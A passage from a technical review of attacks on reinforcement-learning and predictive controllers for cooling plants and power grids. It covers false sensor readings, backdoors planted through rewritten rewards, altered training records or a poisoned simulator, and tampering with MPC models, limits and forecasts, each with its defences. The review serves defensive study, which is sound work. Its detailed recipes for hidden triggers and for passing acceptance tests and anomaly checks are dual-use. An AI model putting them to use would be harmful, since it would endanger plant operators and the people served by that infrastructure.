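Assuming that an attacker has a full copy of the controller is a strong assumption, although Broda-Milian and colleagues suggest that one could leak from a backup server or through an employee. Running trial inputs may also be difficult, because each estimate of the gradient takes two trials per reading and a controller in service produces only one action per control interval. An attacker would probably need a separate copy that accepts inputs. Records of past operation are a more realistic starting point, since plants routinely keep them. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, recordings of a different controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target.

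In Broda-Milian and colleagues' tests, an attacker with less access needed larger errors. Working only from past records, the attacker needed errors of about 13% of each reading's range to cancel the most robust policy's energy savings. The team found that errors above 3% were statistically detectable. Random errors of up to 20% had no significant effect.

All these energy results come from simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review, which found that only 11% of studies on RL for building control had applied it in a real building. Fan and colleagues tested their attack on a physical robot driving around an indoor track. Errors chosen by the attack sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random errors within the same bound did so in none of five runs. The team altered the camera data after the software had encoded it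 and did not try to deceive the camera itself. Their result shows that such an attack can work on a physical machine, but a small robot lacks the slower dynamics and lower-level controllers of a cooling plant.

### Training on false readings

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks while it learns, so that it finds actions that still work when the readings are wrong. An early variant, described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024), used ordinary uncertainty in the data instead of a human adversary. It derived a range of possible errors from that uncertainty and trained a voltage controller against bad cases within that range.

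Chung and Zhang used projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks to train a policy that controlled solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformer settings once an hour in a simulated 123-bus network. The policy learned from true readings for the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes. After that, the software replaced true readings with attacked ones about half the time.

In 1,200 simulated hours, an ordinary policy produced 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under the single-step gradient attack, and 5,437 under projected gradient descent (PGD). Each violation is one bus whose voltage was more than 5% from nominal at one hourly step. The policy trained on PGD attacks had no violations under either attack, and its reward without an attack was slightly higher than the ordinary policy's. A policy trained only on the single-step attack had no violations under that attack but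 257 under PGD.

The result is impressive, but the ordinary policy was a poor baseline because it regularly broke the limits even with true readings. Chung and Zhang report that training with attacks also improved exploration, so some of the gain may come from better training in general. In the test, the attacker could change only the voltage readings, not the battery levels or the record of previous actions. A policy that had learned to rely more on the unaltered inputs would do well in this test but might do worse if an attacker falsified them too.

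Chung and Zhang allowed errors of up to 10% of nominal voltage, the full width of the permitted band, so a voltage at the bottom of the band could appear to be at the top. This is a severe test of the policy, but an operator's own checks might catch errors that large.

Broda-Milian and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained their battery policy in alternation with a second policy that learned to attack it. The training reduced the losses from every attack they tried, but the policy used more energy when it was not under attack. Against attackers with a full copy of the policy, they concluded that the protection was generally not worthwhile for a single building, though it might be for a large energy storage site. The training helped more against attackers who had only past records.

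Fan and colleagues tested policies that other researchers had hardened by adversarial training. On a simulated driving task, the hardened policies took 65–72 unsafe steps per episode under attack, against 97 for an unprotected policy. On a drone task they did worse than the unprotected policy, with 108–259 unsafe steps against 66. The hardened policies had trained on random errors or on attacks built from the controller's own estimates of reward and safety, while this attack was built from recordings. Good results against familiar attacks may not carry over to a new one.

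The strength of the training attack is also hard to choose. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while those that are too weak give no useful robustness. Chung and Zhang held back their attacks at the start of training for a similar reason.

### Smoother policies and coarser actions

Another defence is to train the policy to be less sensitive to its inputs, by penalising it when a small change in the observation causes a large change in the action. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the best policy of this kind had fewer than one unsafe step per episode on the driving task, down from 97. But this training can reduce performance, because the policy also responds less to real changes. A cooling policy that barely responds to a false rise of 0.2 °C will also barely respond to a real one. On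 the drone task, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553.

Keeping the system further from its limits can also help. Fan and colleagues found that, on one task, policies that drove more slowly took unsafe steps only at the largest error bound. In a data center, extra cooling provides this margin.

Broda-Milian and colleagues also compared policies that choose from 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging with policies that can choose any value. Their hard-to-detect attack raised consumption by about 2.5 percentage points with fixed levels and 8.5–10.4 points with continuous values, relative to the building's consumption without a controller. The team trained both kinds of policy with the same algorithm, which suggests that the type of action caused the difference. Using fixed levels barely reduced normal performance.

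The advantage of fixed actions may not extend to other tasks. When Wan, Zeng and Sun transferred their load-shedding attack to two other policies, the one with fixed actions suffered more than the one with continuous actions. It could only shed 20% of the load at a bus or none, so changing one decision had a large effect. A battery policy with 20 levels loses very little when it moves to a neighbouring level.

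### Checking whether the readings are plausible

The defences described so far change the policy, while a plausibility check examines the readings before the policy uses them. The simplest kind rejects impossible values, such as negative sunlight. Even this check is useful, because restricting the attacker to each reading's normal range removed more than a third of the attack's effect in Broda-Milian and colleagues' tests.

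Checks can also compare readings over time. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a statistical test to compare a year of false readings, as a set, with the true ones and found no suspicious difference. The same test clearly distinguished the two when applied to the changes from one reading to the next, because the attack calculated its errors afresh at each step and made the readings less steady. However, 97.6% of the individual changes were still within the normal range. The test also used the true readings, which a real operator would not have, and a whole year of data. An attacker who only wants to cause one spike in demand might need far fewer false readings.

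Wan, Zeng and Sun used past readings to repair the data instead of raising an alarm. Their policy received a short history of observations, and the defence replaced the newest one with whichever earlier observation differed from it most. During attacks, the defence cut the time that the voltage was below the recovery standard from 27–39% to 0.7–16%. Without an attack, it reduced the reward by about 5%. The method assumes that the attacker mainly alters the newest observation and that the older ones are still close to the truth. Wan, Zeng and Sun argue that an attacker who knew about the defence would have to spread the errors out, making the attack less effective, but they did not test this experimentally.

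Attackers can also design errors to evade checks. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a generator of false grid data that learns the normal relationships between power flows and voltages from past measurements. In simulation, it achieved a favourable trade-off between causing damage and evading ten machine-learning detectors and conventional bad-data checks. It targeted software that estimates the state of a grid, not a learned controller, but a controller that relies on those estimates would receive the same false information. False forecasts can also mislead a predictive controller, and they are harder to check because no sensor can yet confirm them. Comparing a reading with a second sensor is a stronger test if the attacker cannot tamper with both. A safety monitor that uses the same falsified readings as the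 policy may not detect a problem.

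## Hidden behaviour planted during training

An attacker with access to the training process can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a policy learns in training and shows only when it observes a chosen trigger. The attacker then doesn't have to calculate false readings while the plant is running. The trigger may be a mark in a camera image, an odd value in one reading, or a particular combination of readings. In the invented server room, a backdoored policy would normally choose correctly between high and low cooling, but would pick low cooling whenever the trigger appeared, however hot the room was.

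### Why acceptance tests miss it

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, define a backdoor by two aims. Let $\tau(s)$ be the observation $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ the action the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ the backdoored policy and $\pi$ a clean one. The attacker wants

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^{+}(a^{+}\mid \tau(s))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,|V_{\pi^{+}}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

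The expression on the left is the probability that the policy takes the target action when it observes the trigger. On the right, $V$ is a policy's expected total reward on its normal task, so the attacker wants the backdoored policy to do that task as well as a clean policy does.

An acceptance test measures only normal performance. It typically runs the new controller for some weeks and compares its energy use and limit violations with the old controller's. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes passing such a test an explicit part of the attacker's problem. Performance can drop sharply when the trigger appears. In one simulated control task in *UNIDOOR* (2025), a backdoored policy scored 238 on average without the trigger and −859 with it, far worse than a policy acting at random.

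Even a long test can miss a hidden trigger. Suppose the trigger requires each of four readings to fall within a particular twentieth of its range, and the readings are independent and uniformly distributed. This combination occurs on average once in 160,000 observations. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 10,000 decisions in five weeks, so a five-week test has about a 6% chance of including the trigger. Even if the trigger occurred, the operators would see one strange action and might dismiss it as noise.

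*BACKDOORL* (2021) points out that a user who inspects a purchased policy can spot suspicious program code but can't find a backdoor hidden in the neural network's parameters.

### Changing rewards and training records

TrojDRL, from 2019, was one of the first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning. It adds a trigger to some of the observations during training and replaces the reward with +1 if the policy takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. A stronger version also forces the policy to take the target action. Rathbun and colleagues assume that such an attacker has broken into the computer that runs the training.

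A fixed bonus for the target action doesn't always work, because a policy also learns from later rewards. Suppose the normal action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the task with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the normal action has a value of 99, so a policy trained with a bonus of 1 for the target action still learns to take the normal one.

SleeperNets, the attack that gives the 2024 paper its title, removes this obstacle. It lets the policy complete one episode, meaning a single attempt at the task. Before the policy learns from that episode, the attack estimates the value $V(s')$ of the state that followed each triggered step and rewrites the reward as

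$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=a^{+}]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The training algorithm adds $\gamma V(s')$ for the future, which cancels the last term. The total is then 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, whatever the consequences. SleeperNets also corrects the reward of the preceding step, so that the policy's normal behaviour stays the same.

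In six simulated tasks, including driving, robot navigation and trading, the backdoored policies took the target action 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they earned at least 96.5% of a clean policy's reward. In the trading task, the attack altered as little as 0.0006% of the training steps.

The weakness of SleeperNets is the size of the rewards it writes. In the example above, the normal action would get a reward of −99 in a task where real rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) measured rewards from −5 to +6 when they ran the two older attacks on a video game whose real rewards also lie between 0 and 1. A rule that flags impossible rewards would catch both attacks without false alarms. Such a rule would be easy to write for a cooling plant, since the energy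 used in five minutes can't be negative or exceed what the machines can draw.

The same paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, presents an attack called Q-Incept that keeps every reward within its normal range. Q-Incept finds steps in the training records where the policy chose well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The policy then learns from altered records in which the target action led to a good result. In the example, the target action appears to earn 100, made up of later rewards worth 99 and a permitted bonus of 1, compared with 99 for the normal action.

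Q-Incept reached 100% success on five of seven simulated tasks after altering 0.1–0.3% of the training steps. On the other two, it reached 93% in computer network defence and 62% in highway merging, where it altered 10% of the steps. The older attacks never exceeded 6% on these two tasks once their rewards had to stay within range. Without the changes to recorded actions, Q-Incept's success in network defence fell below 5%.

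Tasks seemed easiest to poison when a single action matters little. In the highway task, a wrong merge causes a crash and ends the run, so the policy has a strong incentive to avoid the target action. Many plants are closer to the easy tasks, because five minutes of poor cooling rarely has serious consequences. For the same reason, an attacker would have to keep the trigger present for many steps to do much harm, unless the policy has a memory. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea mention earlier work on policies with memory, in which backdoors keep working after the trigger disappears.

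### A poisoned simulator

A simulator's developer can plant a backdoor in policies that others train on it, without breaking into any system. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called Daze. The simulator determines what the policy observes and how its actions are carried out, but the developer doesn't know the task or the training algorithm and can neither see nor change the rewards, which users often compute with their own software.

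In 0.3–1% of training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and has the policy choose again, so choosing the target action does not reduce its reward. If the policy chooses any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions usually perform badly, so the user's own reward function penalises the policy for ignoring the trigger. The simulator's physics stays correct throughout, so comparing it with measurements from a real plant might not reveal the manipulation.

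The proof that Daze works assumes that acting at random is never part of the best solution. More exactly, call a policy reasonable if in every state $s$

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{random}}\big[Q_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ and then following the policy. The assumption is that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one that does better in every state. Under this assumption, any optimal policy for the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and is also optimal for the original task. Actual training only approximates an optimal policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee success in practice.

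Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three standard simulated bodies, two robot tasks and four Atari games. The table shows simulation results for the first two groups. For these tasks, an action counted as the target action if each component was within 0.2 of the target on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Task | Target action taken when triggered | Reward without trigger, backdoored policy | Reward, clean policy |
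|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a point) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (crossing after another robot) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (carrying a ball on a plate) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

In the Atari games, the policies took the target action 97.6–99.9% of the time, and their normal scores were similar to those of clean policies. The largest drop in the table was about 11%, on the waiter task, but results varied so much between training runs that a user would struggle to recognise it as a sign of tampering.

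For the three simulated bodies, the trigger was an artificial extra value attached to the observation. These results show that a policy can learn the backdoor, but not that an attacker could get a trigger through real sensors. The robot tasks tested this more directly. Rathbun and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, transferred them to physical robots with depth cameras, and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in view as the trigger. At the intersection, the robot normally waited for the other robot to pass, but drove into it when the foam was in view. With the foam in view, the waiter robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The team presents these as demonstration runs and gives no success rate for the physical robots.

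Whether Daze would work on a cooling plant depends on how much a few random actions worsen performance there. Random setpoints waste energy, so the assumption behind the proof is plausible. But a plant responds slowly, and tight action limits may leave little difference between a good choice and a random one. The penalty for ignoring the trigger could then be too weak for the policy to learn from. Consistent with this, success on the hopping task fell from 92% to 40% when the team cut the random periods to an eighth of their length. A developer could make the random periods longer to compensate, but users might notice.

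### Triggers that reach only some of the sensors

In most of these experiments, the attacker could put the trigger into the observation exactly as planned. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested backdoors on a small physical robot that navigated with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see but couldn't alter the laser readings, which changed with the robot's position.

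Under these conditions, two older attacks, SleeperNets and TrojDRL, triggered the target behaviour in only 21.3% and 34.5% of trials. Huang and colleagues' method trains the policy on a family of slightly different patches, generated by a neural network, with varied size and lighting. It succeeded in 83.5% of trials, compared with 43.4% when it used a single fixed patch. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

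The attacker has to control the training software as well as the data, although the method is described as data poisoning. This is because the method alters 5% of the training steps and also adds a training step of its own that pushes the policy towards the target behaviour.

A plant's policy may combine dozens of readings, and an attacker who can falsify only one or two would face the same difficulty. The drop from 100% in simulation to 21.3% on a robot suggests that success rates from simulation overstate what such an attacker could achieve. But the improved method shows that an attacker can prepare for variation in the other readings during training.

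### What carries over to plants

None of these experiments involved a plant. The nearest published case is probably *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), which planted a backdoor in an RL controller that uses automated vehicles to reduce traffic jams. The triggers, designed from the physics of traffic flow, made the controller either cause stop-and-go waves or crash into the vehicle in front. This controller affects a road network, but it doesn't set temperatures, voltages or flows. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, mentions ordinary poisoning, with no trigger, of an RL agent that sets energy prices. The poisoned data can cost the agent money or raise peak demand. Published tests of a backdoor in a controller for a grid, building or process plant are hard to find, so the evidence that one would work there is indirect.

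Getting the trigger to the policy is harder in a plant than in a game. An attacker who can falsify sensor messages could send it directly, but this takes the same access as the attacks in the previous section. The backdoor would still save the attacker from calculating new errors at every step. A plausibility check may reject a trigger whose values never occur in normal operation, as many of the proofs assume, while a trigger with common values may appear during testing. A rare combination of individually normal readings avoids both problems, although the backdoor may be harder to train.

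Some triggers require no access to the sensors. *Execute Order 66* (2022) poisoned game-playing policies so that they failed when they reached a state chosen by the attacker, with no visible mark added. The equivalent in a plant would be an unusual mixture of weather and load. The attacker would no longer control the timing, but the failure would look like an ordinary mistake in rare conditions. In *BACKDOORL*, the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent in a game, which the policy observes in the normal way. A large electricity customer could similarly trigger a grid controller by varying its own demand, if that demand appears in the controller's readings.

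An attacker can probably reach the training process more easily than the sensors. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, note that developers can outsource much of the work, from data collection to training, because it is expensive. A plant owner may buy the simulator, the software that connects it to the training algorithm, and the computing time from different suppliers. Daze can run in the connecting software alone. Policies trained in a simulator, like Meta's, would be exposed to this kind of attack.

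Zhan and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used no simulator, so Daze doesn't apply to their controllers, but those controllers depend on recorded operating data. The records contain observations, actions and energy use, the same information that Q-Incept alters. They are often kept in site-wide data stores, so someone who can edit those stores may be able to influence the equipment without sending it a command. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed that an attacker can make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice by changing only the rewards in a recorded data set. That policy behaves badly all the time, so tests are more likely to expose it than to expose a backdoor. *TooBadRL* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on hiding backdoors in data sets for offline RL. Altered records can also corrupt the plant model that a predictive controller relies on.

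Chen and colleagues (2021) expected attackers to falsify a grid controller's inputs, since operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm and its internal design is hard to obtain. A secure copy protects a policy from later tampering, such as the backdoor demonstrated in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which an attacker can insert after training without any of the training data. But if an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the secure copy contains it too.

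### Defences

The most basic defence is to control where everything used in training comes from. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, because users can inspect the code, but they warn that inspection can miss an attack. Developers often vary a simulator's conditions at random and add noise to observations and actions to prepare the policy for the real world. A malicious developer could hide the trigger and the random actions among these variations. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the simulator since its release, but it doesn't protect users from a malicious developer.

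Recorded data is easier to check, because a plant often has more than one record of the same event. If the building management system keeps its own log of the commands it received, software can compare that log with the actions in the training data. The comparison would expose the altered actions that Q-Incept depends on, unless the attacker can edit both records. Isolating the training computers from other networks, as both 2024 papers advise, makes the attack harder to carry out.

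Training a new policy from scratch on an independent simulator should remove a backdoor that came from the original simulator, because the new one is unlikely to reward the same response to the same trigger. Operators could also run both policies on the same observations and investigate where they disagree, but this would reveal the backdoor only if the observations included the trigger. Continuing to train the suspect policy on clean data is likely to be less effective, because the trigger never appears and the training does little to change the policy's response to it.

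Independence is hard to achieve. Luo and colleagues didn't have even one sufficiently accurate simulator of their plants. Two simulators may also share software. Vyas and colleagues built a backdoor into a component of the training system, and the backdoor survived complete retraining of the policy. Replacing the simulator would not remove such a backdoor.

Other defences look for the trigger itself. Testing every possible trigger soon becomes impractical. If the trigger is a combination of four readings out of 50, each in one of 20 bands, there are about 37 billion combinations to test, and the policy's response may also depend on the other 46 readings. State sanitisation instead learns from clean observations how the readings normally vary together, and removes whatever doesn't fit before the policy sees it. In a test on the game Q\*bert by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, it cut the success of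 a simple trigger to 18% while the policy continued to play well. They then trained the backdoor to respond to what remained of the trigger after sanitisation. No setting of the defence could stop this version without ruining the policy's normal performance. The same researchers designed the attack and ran the test, but the result shows that a defence can fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

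Sanitisation also needs clean data, which a user of a poisoned simulator may not have. A plant that was running before the learned controller was installed can use its earlier records, which don't depend on the simulator. But those records may not cover the conditions that the new controller creates, and a filter based on them could remove real information about an unusual event.

Limits on actions don't require anyone to find the backdoor. Fixed software outside the policy can reject any setpoint above a certain value, whether the request comes from a trigger, a faulty sensor or poor training. But the limits have to be independent of the learned software. An attacker who poisoned the training data of Luo and colleagues' prediction networks could try to make them predict a safe temperature whenever the trigger appeared. If that worked, the filter would let the harmful action through. A fixed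 maximum on the setpoint would still hold, but the backdoored policy could choose any value below it for as long as the trigger lasted.

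## Tampering with the model, cost or limits in predictive control

A backdoor is spread across a neural network's parameters, where nobody can read it. A predictive controller is easier to inspect, because its plant model, cost and limits are usually separate items that engineers can read and edit. An attacker who gains access to them can change a single number without retraining anything. With its limits and forecasts written out, the planning problem that model predictive control (MPC) solves at each step is

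$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(\hat s_k,a_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_{k+1}=f(\hat s_k,a_k,\hat d_k),\quad g(\hat s_{k+1},a_k)\le b$$

An attacker can falsify the latest measurement, $\hat s_0$, as with any other controller. The problem also has four other inputs that an attacker could alter:

- The plant model $f$ predicts the next state from the current state, the action and outside conditions.
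- The cost $c$ ranks the possible actions, for example by the price of the energy they use.
- The limits $b$ rule out some actions and some predicted states, with $g$ collecting the quantities they apply to.
- The forecasts $\hat d_k$ describe things the controller can't influence, such as weather or electricity demand.

### Four alterations in one room

In an invented example, computers warm a room by 2 °C per step. Each unit of cooling removes 1 °C, and the temperature limit is 27 °C. The controller predicts the temperature one step ahead and uses the least cooling that keeps the prediction within the limit. With correct inputs, the room settles at 27 °C with two units of cooling per step.

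Suppose an attacker changes the model so that each unit of cooling appears to remove 2 °C. At 27 °C the controller applies one unit, which the model predicts will cancel the heat gain, but the room warms to 28 °C. The controller then applies 1.5 units and the room reaches 28.5 °C. The temperature settles at 29 °C, where the controller applies two units and predicts 29 + 2 − 4 = 27 °C. The next reading is still 29 °C, so anyone who compares predictions with measurements will notice the error.

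If the attacker instead changes the stored limit to 29 °C, the room also settles at 29 °C, but every prediction is now right, so checking prediction error doesn't reveal the attack. Energy use doesn't reveal it either, because this room needs two units of cooling per step to hold any steady temperature.

| Altered input | Change | Room temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 °C | 27 °C |
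| Plant model | A unit of cooling appears to remove 2 °C | 29 °C | 27 °C |
| Limit | 29 °C instead of 27 °C | 29 °C | 29 °C |
| Forecast | No heat gain instead of 2 °C per step | 29 °C | 27 °C |
| Cost | Cooling earns a reward | Falls as fast as the equipment allows | Correct |

As long as the temperature limit is a hard constraint, a false cost can waste energy but can't push the room above 27 °C. Some controllers instead put the limit into the cost as a penalty, as Zhan and colleagues did in their reward. Suppose a unit of cooling costs 1 and each degree above 27 °C adds a penalty of 1.1. The controller cools the room because the penalty is higher than the cost of cooling. If an attacker lowers the penalty to 0.9, the controller stops cooling and the room warms by 2 °C at every step, even though the predictions are still correct.

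### Altered limits and altered costs

Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, compared attacks on limits with attacks on costs. They used hypergames, an extension of game theory in which players can have different beliefs about the game. The attacker has a fixed budget for changing the numbers that the controller uses, and chooses the change that does the most harm once the controller has optimised using the false numbers. Deceiving the controller in this way may be enough to cause harm without changing the plant itself. Bakker and colleagues found that altering limits can be more effective than altering the parameters of the cost.

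Degrees and money have no common unit, so comparing a change in a temperature limit with a change in price depends on how large a change the analyst allows in each. Limits can still matter more. In the room example, raising the limit by 2 °C raises the temperature by exactly 2 °C, while doubling the price of cooling has no effect, because the cheapest choice is still to use just enough cooling to meet the limit.

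Bakker and colleagues also distinguish tightened limits from relaxed ones. A tightened limit has the same effect whether the real limit has changed or the controller has only received a false value. In both cases, the controller stays within the limit, operates at a higher cost, and calculates that cost correctly. With a relaxed limit, the controller may run the plant into a physical limit or damage it by driving it toward an impossible state. An attacker could also tighten several limits until no action satisfies them all, as happened by accident in Luo and colleagues' trial.

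An operator who suspects tampering could work out which change would do the most harm and correct for it. But an attacker who expects this can choose a different change, a tactic Bakker and colleagues call a double bluff.

### False forecasts

Forecasts are harder to lock away than limits, because new ones keep arriving from outside the plant. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, calculated the most harmful false forecast for a simple controller with a linear plant model and a quadratic cost. If $S$ is the true series, such as electricity demand over the coming hours, and $\hat S$ the false one, the extra cost is

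$$\Delta J=(\hat S-S)^{\top}\,\Psi\,(\hat S-S)$$

For a total error of size $\delta$, the worst false forecast adds $\delta$ times the unit eigenvector of the matrix $\Psi$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, and raises the cost by $\delta^2\lambda_1$. Because $\Psi$ depends only on the plant model and the cost, an attacker who knows both can compute this error in advance, without knowing the true demand or the current state of the plant.

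Li and colleagues tested false forecasts on a simulated grid battery, using real hourly demand data from the eastern United States. The controller tried to keep the battery half full while limiting how much it charged and discharged. False forecasts with errors of three increasing sizes raised its control cost by 85%, 1,000% and 8,500% on average, while random errors of the same size raised it much less.

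The largest figure probably overstates the danger to a working MPC system. In the cost formula, the controller makes one plan for all 120 hours from the battery's starting charge and carries it out unchanged. A forecast error of one unit every hour in the same direction can leave the battery over 100 units from its intended charge. A controller that measures the charge every hour and replans would stop most of this error from building up.

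Attackers can also target something other than cost. In the same battery test, false forecasts designed to raise the peak rate of charging or discharging increased it by up to 53%, at which point it reached the controller's own limit. Others designed to raise the total amount of charging and discharging increased it by up to 12%, which could shorten the battery's life. The attack on the peak changed only a few hours of the forecast, while the attack on the total changed nearly every hour. Li and colleagues point out that such attacks may not raise the control cost much, so an operator who monitors only the cost could miss them.

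### Poisoned data

When a controller's model comes from recorded data, an attacker can alter the data so that the design process produces a bad controller. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that such an attack can always make a linear plant unstable if the controller uses full-state measurements. The attacker does not need to know the plant model or the method used to design the controller.

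The idea is easiest to follow for a plant with one state, such as a temperature's deviation from its setpoint. Under control, each step multiplies the deviation by some factor $\lambda$. The deviation dies out if $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, and grows if $\lambda$ lies outside that range. The attacker changes the records so that the plant's response seems to include an extra $\delta$ times the current deviation. Engineers then design a controller that gives a stable factor $\tilde\lambda$ according to the records, but the true factor is

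$$\lambda=\tilde\lambda-\delta$$

If $\delta=2$ and $\tilde\lambda$ is between −1 and 1, then $\lambda$ is between −3 and −1, so the real plant overshoots its setpoint by more at every step. Every design that looks stable on the poisoned records is unstable on the real plant, so the attacker doesn't need to know the design method. Digge and colleagues also show how to alter the records so that they still form one continuous history.

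This attack makes the plant appear to behave very differently. A room that loses a tenth of its deviation at each step when left alone would seem to almost triple it. Engineers who know roughly how the room behaves should reject such a model. However, Digge and colleagues point out that some newer methods design the controller directly from data, skipping the modelling step where engineers would normally notice the problem. A supervised trial would probably still expose the attack because the instability, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger.

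In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) looked for poisoned data that would pass an automatic check. The check finds the best-fitting model among all the plant models that the engineers consider possible. It then scores how badly that model fits the data and raises an alarm if the score is too high. The attacker applies one fixed transformation to every sensor reading during data collection. Tsuboi and colleagues identified exactly which transformations leave the score unchanged, whatever the data.

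In the simplest case, an attacker reverses the sign of every measured deviation. A model in which cooling warms the room then fits the altered records as well as a model of the real plant fits the true ones. A standard design method applied to the altered records produces a controller that does the opposite of what it should.

In a simulated suspension system, the attack raised the closed-loop spectral radius from 0.924 to 2.674. The spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each step, so a value above 1 means instability. The anomaly score stayed at practically zero. An older attack that changed the data by a similar amount raised the spectral radius to only 1.234 and produced an anomaly score of about 22,000.

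Tsuboi and colleagues favour the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows the true plant model and that the engineers have no prior knowledge of how the plant responds to its inputs. Anyone who knows that cooling lowers the temperature could reject the sign-reversed records at once. Luo and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to test how predictions respond to a changed action. Tsuboi and colleagues' attack also needed large changes to the data. When they penalised large changes strongly enough, the spectral radius fell to between 0.95 and 0.99, so the plant remained stable.

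### What poisoned data can't prove

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that no method can reliably detect arbitrary poisoning from the data set alone. Suppose the records show one thermometer's reading moving half as much as another's. Someone may have altered the log, or the first thermometer may be in a place where the temperature varies half as much. Both explanations produce the same numbers, so no detector can tell them apart without other information. Knowing the maximum number of sensors an attacker could have altered isn't enough by itself, but it can help when engineers already know how each sensor relates to the plant's state, because they can then check the sensors against one another.

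Two further results apply when only some of a plant's records are in protected storage. The unprotected records can't improve any worst-case guarantee, because an attacker could have written anything in them. They also can't be used to certify that the quantity they describe stays within a hard limit. The real plant may well stay within the limit, but the data are also consistent with a plant that exceeds it.

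Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protected storage for the records of every measurement with a hard safety limit. In a data center, this could mean protecting the logs of server-inlet temperatures before those of less critical readings.

### Signed settings and offset correction

A digital signature is best suited to settings that rarely change, such as limits and cost weights. Engineers sign the approved file, and the controller loads it only if the signature matches. This stops an attacker who can edit the file but doesn't have the signing key, but not one who has taken over an engineer's account or who changes the values in memory after they are loaded. A signature also can't correct a limit that an engineer entered wrongly.

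Signatures are less useful for checking models and forecasts. If a controller refits its model every day, software has to sign each new model automatically, and the signature shows where the model came from but not whether its training data were sound. A signed forecast from a weather service may still be wrong if an attacker got into the service itself.

Offset correction compensates for a wrong model by adding the latest prediction error to the next prediction. In the room where cooling is twice as strong in the model as in reality, the temperature first rises to 28 °C, as it would without the correction. The controller then allows for the error, and the room returns to 27 °C after four steps. The temperature dips slightly below 27 °C before settling there, although the model is still wrong. The correction settles at 2 °C, so operators who monitor it can tell that something is wrong with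 the model.

Offset correction does not counter the altered limit, because there is no prediction error to correct. It can also enlarge the temperature swings caused by a changing forecast error. Suppose the true heat gain is 2 °C per step and an attacker alternates the forecast between 1.5 and 2.5 °C. Without correction, the room alternates between 27.5 and 26.5 °C. With correction, it alternates between 28 and 26 °C, because the controller corrects for the previous step's error, which is the opposite of the current one. Offset correction also relies on accurate readings, since a false reading leads to the wrong correction.

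To detect an altered limit, operators need a second copy of it that the attacker can't access. An alarm with its own sensor and its own 27 °C limit would go off if the temperature reached 29 °C, whether the attacker had changed the model, the forecast or the controller's limit.

### Robust MPC

Ordinary MPC often plans right up to a limit. Robust MPC leaves a margin for errors up to a chosen size. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a common version called tube MPC, which replaces the original limits with

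$$\hat s_k\in\mathcal X\ominus Z,\qquad a_k\in\mathcal U\ominus KZ$$

Here $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the sets of permitted states and actions, and $Z$ contains the deviations from the plan that disturbances can cause. The symbol $\ominus$ means shrinking a set so that any point left in it stays within the original set after a deviation is added. The feedback rule $K$ steers the real plant back towards the plan, so the action limits must also leave room for its corrections.

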